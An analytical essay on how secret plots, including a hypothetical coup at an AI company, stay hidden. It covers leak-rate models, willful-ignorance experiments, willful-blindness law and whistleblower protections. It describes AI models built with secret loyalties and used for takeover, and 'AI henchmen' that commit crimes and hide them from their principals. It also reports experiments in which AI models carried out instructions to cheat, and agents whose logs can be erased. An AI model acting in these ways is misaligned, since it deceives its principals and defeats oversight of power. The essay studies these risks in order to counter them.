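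Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes how tenting worked while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry. Only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the rules separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Katyal expected criminal groups to have the same problems.

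Tenting and the secrecy around Dragonfly mainly kept outsiders from learning about a project, while the people inside generally knew what they were building. A leader who relies on compartmentalization has to deceive the people doing the work, as the Manhattan Project's leaders did, which is harder because those people see the work every day. The company cases are therefore better evidence of how colleagues react to a secret than of how long the people working on it can remain ignorant.

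Tenting could still help a plot by making secrecy look normal. Suppose a company has ten restricted projects and one of them serves a crime. An employee who knows only that a project is restricted should put the chance that it is the criminal one at 10 percent. If the company restricts more projects for ordinary security reasons, bringing the total to 200, the chance falls to 0.5 percent. The secrecy would then give the employee almost no reason to suspect the project, and would do very little to meet the belief requirement for willful blindness.

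More recent reports suggest that OpenAI's controls were uneven. In October 2026 the company disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the concerns were about access to code, research documents and internal tools, and that OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems. Loose access makes a company easier to spy on, but it also helps employees see what a colleague's odd request is for.

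Employees who share what they know can lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three researchers who it says broke its rules (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They allegedly gave information to an outside AI safety group (Washenko, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, 2026). An employee who suspected a plot and wanted an outsider's opinion would have to consider the same risk.

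### How the odds change with the number of helpers

Suppose each helper independently has a 2 percent chance of discovering the plan and reporting it. Each then has a 98 percent chance of staying silent, so the chance that 20 helpers all stay silent is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. With 200 helpers, it is 0.98^200, or about 1.8 percent. The chance of keeping the secret falls below half at 35 helpers.

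Real helpers are not independent. If they all hear the same cover story, it may fool everybody or make many of them suspicious at once, depending on how convincing it is. People on the same team also talk to one another. In every row of the table, each helper has an average 2 percent chance of discovering and reporting the plan, but the chance that nobody reports it varies a great deal.

| How discovery works | All 20 helpers stay silent | All 200 helpers stay silent |
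|---|---|---|
| Each helper has a separate 2% chance | 67% | 1.8% |
| The cover story is equally likely to be fairly good (1% chance each) or fairly bad (3% each) | 68% | 6.8% |
| The cover story is perfect four times in five, and otherwise each helper has a 10% chance | 82% | 80% |
| Each team of 20 discovers and reports the plan together, with a 2% chance per team | 98% | 82% |

If one cover story can fool everyone, adding helpers hardly increases the risk of exposure. In the third row, a leader with 200 helpers is almost as safe as one with 20, because the risk depends almost entirely on whether the story is good. The simple calculation can therefore greatly underestimate a large plot's chance of staying secret.

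However, when a shared cover story fails, more people report the plan. In the third row, an average of 20 of the 200 helpers would report it if the story is bad, compared with four in the first row. The leader might persuade one worried engineer not to report the plan, but probably not 20. Everyone can also learn of the plan at once from a public event, as the soldiers in Seoul did from President Yoon's televised declaration.

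### Grimes's estimate of how often people leak

The 2 percent in these examples is invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a real rate in order to test claims such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. His model gives the chance that a secret comes out within *t* years as

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the chance that each person exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is φ, which the model treats as the yearly rate of exposure.

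Grimes estimated *p*, the chance per person per year that a secret is exposed, from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time the secret came out. His estimates run from about 4 in a million for PRISM to 245 in a million for the FBI. At the PRISM rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure, compared with about 42 people at the FBI rate.

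These estimates are very rough. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's employees, although far fewer must have known about the programme, and this makes people look better at keeping secrets than they are. He also used only secrets that came out, which makes people look worse at it. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks his lowest estimate is still generous to conspirators.

Dragonfly suggests he is right about that. If 300 people knew about it and the news came out after 16 months, the same method gives a rate of about 2,450 in a million, ten times the FBI figure. At that rate, a group of 200 informed people would have about a 32 percent chance of exposure within a year, compared with 5 percent at the FBI rate and less than 0.1 percent at the PRISM rate. One project at an unusually outspoken company proves little, but it shows that the estimate depends heavily on which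 secret is used to calculate the rate.

Because φ can never exceed 1, the model also caps the chance of exposure in the first year at about 63 percent, even for a million conspirators. This odd limit matters when leaks are common. If 200 helpers each had a 2 percent chance of leaking per year, the model would give about a 63 percent chance of exposure, whereas multiplying their chances of staying silent leaves a 98 percent chance that at least one leaks. At the leak rates Grimes used, the difference is negligible for a few hundred people.

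Readers found a more obvious error within days. The original paper also covered one-off secrets whose keepers gradually die, and its graph showed the chance of exposure rising to 38 percent after 29 years and then falling. The graph was supposed to show the chance that the secret had *ever* come out, which cannot fall. Critics in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) attacked the equations, and one also called the values Grimes used in them "completely unsupportable".

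In March 2016, Grimes's *Correction* replaced *tφ* with an integral that adds up the risk as the number of conspirators changes, so the chance of exposure never falls over time. The original paper had put the 5 percent limit for a one-off secret at around 650 people; the corrected figure is 1,328 over ten years. The results for groups of constant size did not change, and Grimes used the corrected formula in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The error makes little difference to a coup plot, which needs to stay secret for months or a few years and involves roughly the same people throughout.

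Much more importantly, *N* includes only people who know the secret. Applied to the Manhattan Project, the PRISM rate gives a 71 percent chance of exposure over three years if *N* includes all 130,000 workers, but only about 1.2 percent if it includes a thousand. Compartmentalization therefore looks extremely effective in this model, and Grimes thinks that secrets last mainly because few people share them. But the model assumes that the other 129,000 workers can never work out what they are doing. It also treats every leak as the end of the conspiracy, whereas the Los Alamos spies leaked to a foreign government that also had good reason to keep the secret.

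### Do people ask?

An unwitting helper can report a plan only after noticing something strange and investigating it. Economists have tested whether people investigate when the answer might oblige them to behave better.

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants divide money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. In the ordinary version, participants could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or split the money equally at $5 each. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 74 percent chose the equal split.

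In another version, participants still got $6 for option A and $5 for option B, but did not know how either would affect the stranger. There was an even chance that the stranger's payoffs were swapped, making option A better for both of them. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent did not, and 86 percent of those took the $6. Among participants who clicked and learned that taking the $6 would hurt the stranger, only 25 percent took it.

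Other researchers have repeated this result many times. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews 14 published studies in which between 16 and 73 percent of participants stayed ignorant, with a median of 44 percent. Small changes in the design made a large difference. In one experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to see the information, and fewer still when they saw it unless they opted out. Time pressure made ignorance more common.

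*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type and found that 40 percent of participants avoided information that was easy to get. Participants who could avoid it behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often than those who received it automatically. Reynolds (2023), in *Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?*, reports that most of the studies took place in Germany and the United States, and that people who chose to see the information were 6.9 points more altruistic than people who received it without asking. If the same is true at work, the employees who ask what a task is for are also the most likely to refuse it once they know.

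It is less clear why people avoid the information. Vu and colleagues think many want an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves. Spiekermann mentions that some participants may honestly believe fairness requires less of them when they are unsure of the consequences. Grossman and Hua point out that some are not paying attention. Even a participant who deliberately chooses not to press the button may meet neither requirement of *Global-Tech*.

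The experiments may make people look more curious than they would be at the AI company. Participants knew there was something to find out and could always get a true answer for free. Nobody tells the engineer that the access change might have a hidden purpose. Asking may annoy the executive, and the answer would be the cover purpose. But the participants risked only a few dollars of a stranger's money, and an engineer who suspected a coup would have a much stronger reason to investigate.

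The 60 percent who did look are still a rough guide to one part of the 2 percent figure. Suppose one helper in ten notices something odd, 60 percent of those ask about it, and a fifth of those who ask disbelieve the answer and report what they noticed. Each helper then has a 1.2 percent chance of exposing the plan, and if they act independently, there is about a 9 percent chance that 200 helpers will all stay silent. If fear of losing their jobs makes people half as likely to report, the chance of silence rises to 30 percent. It also rises to 30 percent if, instead, only one helper in 20 notices anything odd, as a leader hopes to achieve by dividing the work.

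## Do AI systems make it easier to divide a plan this way?

A leader can also lower the risk of exposure by involving fewer people. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If an agent leases the computers and drafts the memo on emergency powers, the executive at the AI company no longer has to deceive a manager or a lawyer.

### Replacing the helpers

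Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for most helpers. AI systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design could replace soldiers, civil servants and other workers while obeying a single person. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain.

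The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys whoever is in charge. In one of the scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. At the AI company in the running example, such a system would probably change the approval list when told to, because the change does not appear illegal, and the executive would no longer need the engineer or a cover story.

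An AI system might also be secretly loyal to someone. An executive could order AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into the one after. Eventually, an army could buy robots that obeyed the executive. The officers who tested and installed those robots would be unwitting helpers, like the pharmacist who trusted the warden's forged note. AI could therefore mean fewer deceived people inside the company but new ones outside it. Forethought also warns that a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else could match.

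The April 2025 paper said that all of this required AI far beyond what then existed. It said that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because the work still took so much human labour. AI has advanced quickly since then, and in some cases it has replaced a team. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, cites Anthropic's report from November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used its model Claude against about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases. The attack would once have taken a team of hackers, but Claude did most of it autonomously. This is good evidence that a few people can now do some criminal work that used to take many, though stealing data is much easier than taking over a country.

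The number of people left to deceive depends on how much of the work AI does and whether it takes over whole jobs or part of each one. Suppose a plot needs the work of 200 people and AI does nine-tenths of it. If AI replaces 180 of them, 20 remain, and at the 2 percent risk per person used earlier, the chance that nobody exposes the plan rises from 1.8 to 67 percent. If AI instead does nine-tenths of each person's job, all 200 remain, and they may see more of the plan than before because they now check work that other people used to do.

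### Agents that hire strangers

Agents can also divide work among themselves. Andon Labs, an AI company, uses them to run real businesses, including a café and a shop. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts like a chief executive, with other agents handling purchasing, customers and deliveries. An agent that handles only purchasing may have as little information about the overall purpose as the manager who signs the computer lease.

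A lead agent could remove one of the main drawbacks of compartmentalization, the poor coordination that Katyal described, by holding the whole plan and telling each specialist only what they need to know. O'Keefe et al. point out that an agent without selfish motives would be less likely than a person to betray its principal (the person it works for) in exchange for a plea bargain.

Agents have started hiring people too. When the Andon Labs café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. According to Fortune, Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so they can ask a human employer about their work.

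Workers on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for short jobs, have less information to judge from. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed there on February 20, 2026, soon after the site's launch. Of these, 99 had come through channels built for software, but people can use those channels too, so AI agents may not have chosen to post them. The median pay was $25 per worker. Krook quotes an advertisement for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man named David outside Soho House Barcelona at 19:30 on February 13.

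The listings offered 12,049 places for workers but recorded only 295 hires. Posters had marked 37 jobs as completed, and 35 of those had no recorded hires. In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported that more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to the platform, though that figure doesn't measure how many found work. RentAHuman shows that software can advertise for human helpers cheaply, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent could manage hundreds of them well enough to carry out a complicated plan.

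Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers see a task's description but not its purpose. They usually cannot tell whether an AI agent is hiring them either, because the platform's data labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used the software channels. Safeguards that judge each request separately can miss a purpose spread across many requests for much the same reason these workers can.

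Krook explains that such a worker would often be an innocent agent in law. Having an AI agent between the leader and the worker does not change the leader's liability, as long as the leader intended the crime.

Krook adds that a worker who suspects a crime and takes a "don't ask questions" approach might be guilty through willful ignorance. That would be hard to prove under *Global-Tech*. A stranger who runs one errand has no colleagues to exchange information with, probably has no professional duty to investigate, and sees few of the signs that might make a crime seem highly probable. The engineer at least knows who is on the new approval list. If agents become good at managing this kind of work, more of a leader's helpers could be people to whom the willful blindness doctrine hardly applies.

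### AI henchmen

O'Keefe et al. use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principal and obey the law only when doing so serves the principal's interests. A henchman would still avoid most crimes, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. But it would commit a crime that was worth the risk to the principal. It might also hide the crime from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. O'Keefe et al. compare this to middle managers who break the law to meet their targets and hide it from their superiors.

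In the plots discussed so far, the leader keeps the helpers ignorant, but a henchman that hid its crimes would keep its superior ignorant. The executive at the AI company already knows the plan and would gain little from this, but the manager could gain much more. Suppose the executive tells the manager to obtain computing capacity at half the market price, and the manager passes the instruction to an AI agent without asking how the agent will do it.

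Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people are more willing to cheat through a machine than on their own (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). In their first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and could earn one cent for each point reported, up to 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the others had to delegate the reports to a simple program. Among those who delegated, the amount of cheating depended heavily on how they instructed the program.

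| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Specified what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let those in the three machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they showed nearly the same pattern. People seem more willing to cheat when they can avoid stating exactly what the machine should do. The 15 percent figure may overstate this, because the researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and some participants may not have thought of the dial as an instruction to lie. But the results held up when the researchers reworded the labels.

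Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. In the die-roll task, participants were not significantly more likely to ask the AI to cheat than to ask the human. In a similar experiment, participants could hide income from a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended AI agents to declare slightly less of the income than human agents (82.9 percent versus 85.0 percent).

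Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by obeying. AI models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task. Compliance generally fell when the researchers added warnings against dishonesty, but usually not to zero.

The researchers used older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Misreporting a die roll for a few cents is also very different from helping with a coup. The finding about vague instructions seems more likely to hold, because it concerns how people behave rather than which model they use.

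If the difference in obedience carried over to a plot, a leader might not need to divide the work at all. Suppose a plan has five openly dishonest tasks, each requiring a different agent to cooperate. If each human independently has a 40 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 1 percent. With AI agents that each have a 95 percent chance, it is about 77 percent. Agents that obedient would not need a cover story, so the leader would have less need to compartmentalize the plan, which takes effort and makes the work less efficient.

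### Can an AI agent be guilty?

A human helper who knows the plan can go to prison, but an AI agent with the whole plan in its memory cannot currently be guilty of a crime, so the law has no additional person to deter. Krook explains that the law treats AI as software or property, without legal personhood or a guilty mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, leaves open whether this might change if AI systems surpass people in almost everything.

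The leader who gives the orders is still liable. According to Just Security, the AI's involvement leaves the legal analysis of someone who uses it to commit a crime "essentially unchanged." Section 2(b), the federal innocent agent rule, does not say that a person must carry out the act. The Model Penal Code's version refers to a *person*, which an AI agent is not, but a court could avoid that difficulty by treating the agent as a tool and the leader as having committed the crime directly.

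Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend the scheme, the developer did not foresee it, and the people the agent hired may not have understood it, so perhaps nobody is guilty. Krook would address this partly through strict liability, which would make users and hired workers liable for commonly known risks without proof of a guilty mind.

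Krook suggests that a user who wanted an agent to commit one crime may be liable if it commits a larger crime of the same kind that the user foresaw as possible. This relies on *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1985 ruling whose approach the UK Supreme Court rejected in *Jogee*. Foresight is now only evidence of intention, so the gap in English law is probably wider than Krook suggests.

Scholars disagree about whether an AI system can know or intend anything. O'Keefe et al. cite Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI systems as agents without intentions. On another view, an intention is largely a disposition to pursue a goal and adjust one's actions to reach it, and an AI system can have that disposition even if it feels nothing. If an AI agent tries several lies to get money from a vulnerable person, it is hard to describe its behavior without saying that it meant to get the money.

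O'Keefe et al. think the law can choose a workable rule without settling what minds are. Courts already infer people's mental states from outward evidence. For AI, courts might presume that an AI agent knows any information it received for a task, or look at the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This reasoning is imperfect evidence because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Researchers are also studying models' internal workings, which might eventually show whether a model foresaw a result.

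Legislators could also drop the mental element and ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. That would make it possible to call an agent's conduct unlawful without claiming that the agent has a mind. But it would not deter an agent that is indifferent to punishment, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that follow the law.

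The dispute could matter more for companies. Suppose a single AI agent changes the approval list, drafts the memo and leases the computers. That agent has all the facts that were divided among three employees. If courts attributed its knowledge to the company, as they can with an employee's, prosecutors would not need the disputed doctrine of collective knowledge to combine those facts. They would still have to show that the agent understood what the facts meant together.

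The case law so far offers only slight support for this. Just Security discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The case was a civil claim for negligence, and the tribunal relied on the airline's responsibility for its own website. It did not treat the chatbot as an employee or decide what it knew.

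### Is it willful blindness to leave the logs unread?

Suppose the agent that the manager told to find cheap computing capacity succeeds within an hour. The manager thinks it highly probable that the agent has broken into someone's network. The agent has kept a log of its actions, but the manager never opens it, and tells the agent to continue. Anyone applying the willful blindness doctrine here has to reason from cases about people.

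The manager meets the belief requirement. The avoidance requirement is harder to meet because leaving a log closed is only a failure to look. Under *Macias*, the manager resembles Janis, the landlord who never drove down the side street to see what his tenants were doing. Logs can be long and tedious, and many people who use agents never read them, so an unread log is weak evidence of why the manager stayed ignorant.

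However, the manager could ask the agent for a short summary, which is the kind of "reliable, quick, and ordinary" check that Husak and Callender think a suspicious person should make. A court that followed *Lange*, the Second Circuit case, might find the situation so suspicious that failing to check was enough to show willful blindness. The manager's position would also be worse if the job included supervising the agent, since *Macias* makes an exception for people who have a duty to ask.

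A prosecutor's case becomes much easier if the manager turns the log off, deletes it unread, or tells the agent to report results and leave out the methods. These are deliberate actions, and the last is very close to telling a human subordinate "I don't want to know." O'Keefe et al. mention that ChatGPT has a temporary mode whose conversations OpenAI deletes after thirty days. Someone who switches to such a setting after becoming suspicious may be deliberately avoiding knowledge, which is not necessarily true of someone who has always used it for privacy.

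If a henchman hides its crimes without being told to, the manager has done nothing to remain ignorant and would probably not be willfully blind. It would be different if the manager chose the agent because it was known to behave this way. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people picked an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

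The Model Penal Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge only for existing facts. When the manager first gives the agent its goal, any break-in is still in the future, so to count as knowing, the manager would have to be practically certain that it will happen. Once the agent has broken in, the crime is an existing fact, so a manager who suspects it and lets the agent carry on is at greater legal risk under the Code than one who only set the original goal.

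None of this helps the executive much. An executive who tells agents to prepare a takeover knows what they are preparing, whether or not anyone reads the logs. Leaving the logs unread could protect the executive only from charges over other crimes the agents committed along the way.

### Soldiers and records

The strongest reason to doubt that AI makes a seizure of power easier to hide is that somebody still has to take physical control. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes businesses with no human decision-makers, but Fortune notes that they still employ people for work the AI cannot do, such as pouring coffee. Holding a parliament is a much larger task. The plotters in Seoul and Istanbul needed soldiers to keep obeying after everyone knew what was happening, and a stranger earning $25 for an errand would have even less reason to stay than those soldiers did.

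Forethought expects robots to weaken this objection eventually. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. A leader would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out. But armies would first have to deploy fully autonomous weapons widely, or the plotters would have to build their own in secret. Until then, a military coup will still require many people, and they will learn its purpose when it starts.

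The objection applies less to an executive coup, because a head of state already commands the security forces and may mainly need legal opinions, lists of opponents and loyal administrators. Much of this is office work. O'Keefe et al. imagine a president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate a rival candidate. Goldsmith's check on presidents depends on subordinates who fear prosecution, and that part of the chain of command would have none.

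AI agents also tend to create records. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. People can later dispute what a leader told a human helper in private, but a typed instruction preserves what the leader wanted in the leader's own words. Krook expects prosecutors to use such instructions as evidence and cites *The New York Times v. Microsoft* as precedent for ordering people to preserve chat logs. Even RentAHuman leaves records, since Mehta and Deshkumar could download every active public listing without logging in.

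Leaders may be able to delete or hide the records. O'Keefe et al. warn that AI henchmen, unlike human witnesses, could have erasable memory. An outsider who rents a commercial model cannot easily delete the provider's copy of the conversation, but the executive who runs the AI company might be able to. A president could classify the logs of a government system.

Records also do little to deter a leader who expects to win, because after a takeover the leader may be able to choose the prosecutors. Someone outside the leader's control may be able to stop the takeover if they read the log before it happens.

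## What could make a divided plan visible to those working on it?

Compartmentalization hides a plot partly because each helper sees only one warning sign, such as a skipped review. Suppose that one large project in 10,000 serves a plot, and that each task has an 80 percent chance of showing a warning sign in a plot and a 1 percent chance in an honest project. An engineer who sees one sign should put the chance of a plot at only 0.8 percent. Someone who sees signs in both the engineer's and the manager's tasks should put it at 39 percent, and someone who also sees one in the lawyer's task should put it at 98 percent.

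These invented figures assume that signs appear independently in honest projects, which is often untrue. An honest but secret merger might produce a skipped review, an unusual legal memo and a lease under another company's name, all together. Still, the example shows why bringing the fragments together may help more than making each helper more alert.

### Teaching staff the warning signs

A company could train employees to recognize what an unlawful project might look like from the inside. The training could mention changes that leave one executive's allies in control of a model, or orders to hide a task from the security team. An engineer who has never thought about coups may find a new approval list merely inconvenient, but might ask about it after such training.

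Under *Global-Tech*, training mainly affects the belief requirement. An engineer can sit through a course and still miss the sign it described, but a prosecutor could use the attendance record as evidence that the engineer recognised the sign. Jurors would also find it harder to accept that the idea of a plot had never occurred to the engineer.

Training alone does not affect the avoidance requirement. An engineer who learns the signs, sees one and says nothing has still done nothing to avoid the truth. The result may change if the company also orders staff to question certain requests, because silence then breaches a duty and the Seventh Circuit can treat that breach as avoidance.

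The main danger is hindsight. At 0.8 percent, an engineer could reasonably dismiss a single sign, but jurors who know how the plot ended may think the training made it obvious. Leaders can also read the list of signs and try to make their requests look normal, but a request that goes through the normal review reaches more people who might object.

### Putting the purpose in writing

A company could require anyone requesting a sensitive task, such as changing who controls a powerful model or leasing a large amount of computing capacity, to sign a statement of its purpose. If an executive wrote "routine maintenance" on a request to remove all but two approvers, the engineer assigned to it could ask why maintenance requires that change.

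The executive could write a better lie, and a plausible lie may reassure the engineer more on paper than in conversation. The written statement would support the engineer's defence of honest belief and give prosecutors evidence against the executive, but it would not reveal the plot. Written statements are more useful against a leader who tells different helpers different stories. If the engineer's statement describes maintenance and the manager's describes a research project, anyone who reads both can ask why the same two people requested the work.

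Companies should probably attach the statement to each request instead of leaving employees to look it up. In the experiments on willful ignorance, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they saw the information by default. An employee who signed off on the task without reading the statement would also resemble Purvis, who signed without reading, more than Macias, who had nothing to read.

### Letting someone see all the tasks

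A board committee or outside auditor could review the statements together. A reviewer who saw the approval list, the memo and the lease might recognise the plan, even though none of the three helpers could. Forethought recommends that AI developers share information about how they use their computing power, and that their security hold up even against senior executives.

Companies have good reasons to restrict information, and every extra person who knows a secret may leak it. At the leak rate estimated earlier from Google's Dragonfly project, five informed reviewers would have about a 1.2 percent chance of exposing a secret within a year, far lower than if 200 employees knew. But a spy who recruited one reviewer could learn about every sensitive project at once, which is what information tenting is meant to prevent.

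The company could reduce that danger by telling reviewers what each task is for, what it costs and who approved it, but not the technical details. An auditor doesn't need to know how a model works to notice that two people now control it. The auditor would also need to get invoices and access logs from someone other than the executive, because the executive might leave the most revealing tasks out of the record.

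The willful blindness doctrine would also be easier to apply to reviewers who suspected a plot and stayed silent than to junior helpers, because a reviewer's job is to ask questions.

None of this helps much if the leader appoints the reviewers, or is a president who can classify the records. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that no leader can remove certain safeguards alone, such as government oversight of AI companies. It adds that some leaders may consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity.

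### Can someone who sees only a fragment report it?

An employee who suspects wrongdoing may have a lot to lose by speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

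Several laws protect people who report problems at AI companies, and one bill would do so if passed. The example in the table is an engineer who knows only that the executive changed the approval list without the usual review.

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | What the engineer must reasonably believe | Is the odd change enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Someone broke the law | Only if the change itself looks illegal |
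| SB 53, reports of danger | In force | The company's activities pose a specific danger from a "catastrophic risk" | Probably not |
| SB 53, reports of breaches | In force | The company broke SB 53 | Yes, if its published safety framework required the review |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not known to have passed | Someone broke federal law, responded badly to a serious danger, or left a security gap | Perhaps, as a security gap |
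| EU Whistleblower Directive | Due to cover the AI Act since August 2 | Someone broke the AI Act | Only if the change breached that act |

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. The law's protection for employees who report danger is poorly suited to exposing a seizure of power. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a model that commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that carries out a cyberattack on an executive's orders falls outside this definition, however many people it harms. The protection also covers only employees responsible for certain safety risks.

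The protection for reports of breaches is more promising. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and any employee can report a failure to do so. If the framework required a second team to review changes to model access, the engineer could report the missing review without knowing why the executive skipped it. Someone who puts the chance of a plot at only 0.8 percent can still be almost certain that a review was skipped. Companies that want staff to expose divided plans could therefore write specific procedural rules into their frameworks, though SB 53 gives them an incentive to keep the frameworks vague.

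The law has other weaknesses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It doesn't cover contractors. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue. Employees can use the required anonymous channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. Someone who reports a hunch may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them. The company must update its board on reports every quarter, which could be too late if the plotters need only a few weeks.

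Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would cover more people, including contractors, and more kinds of report, including those made to members of Congress. Protecting reports to Congress matters if the plan's leader is a president who controls the federal agencies. The bill would let workers who suffered retaliation recover double back pay, and would bar employers from making workers give up these rights by contract.

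The bill also protects reports of any lapse that could let someone acquire the most advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". The engineer could argue that the new approval list is such a lapse, because it lets two people take the model for themselves. The company would answer that the executive already runs it. Reporting a danger that breaks no law might be harder. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that the bill covers such dangers only where someone has failed to respond appropriately. An engineer who sees one task may not know how others have responded.

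Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved another. Whether the amendment survived is unconfirmed. According to The Information, AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

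In the European Union, reports about breaches of the AI Act, its main AI law, were due to come under the Whistleblower Directive on August 2, 2026 (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The directive protects "reasonable suspicions" as well as firm evidence, which helps someone who has seen only part of a plan. But the suspicion must concern a breach of EU law, and a plot to take over a government is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. Feedback could also be slow, since the Commission's deadline for reports made through its tool is three months, or six in exceptional cases.

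### AI agents that refuse

If AI agents do the work, a warning or a refusal may have to come from them. O'Keefe et al. want the law to require agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse to do anything illegal for the people they serve. They think this is practical because current models can already read statutes and reason about them, so nobody has to translate the law into code. The proposal matters in government because immunity often protects officials and the state from liability afterwards. An agent that refused an unlawful order would do some of what Goldsmith expected from subordinates who feared prosecution.

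Law-following agents might not stop a divided plan, because many of its tasks are lawful. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* imagines a general who tells an AI system to build an AI regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law. If the system follows the law but has no rule against creating lawless AI, it complies. A system trained to be a good citizen recognises that the general is planning a coup, refuses and alerts the authorities.

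Anthropic has chosen something closer to the second approach for its model Claude. Its January 2026 constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have, treats the model as one of the "many hands" that a power grab has traditionally needed. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes a passage saying that, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when Anthropic asks. This rule could cover the change to the approval list, which is probably lawful, but only if Claude recognises what the change is for.

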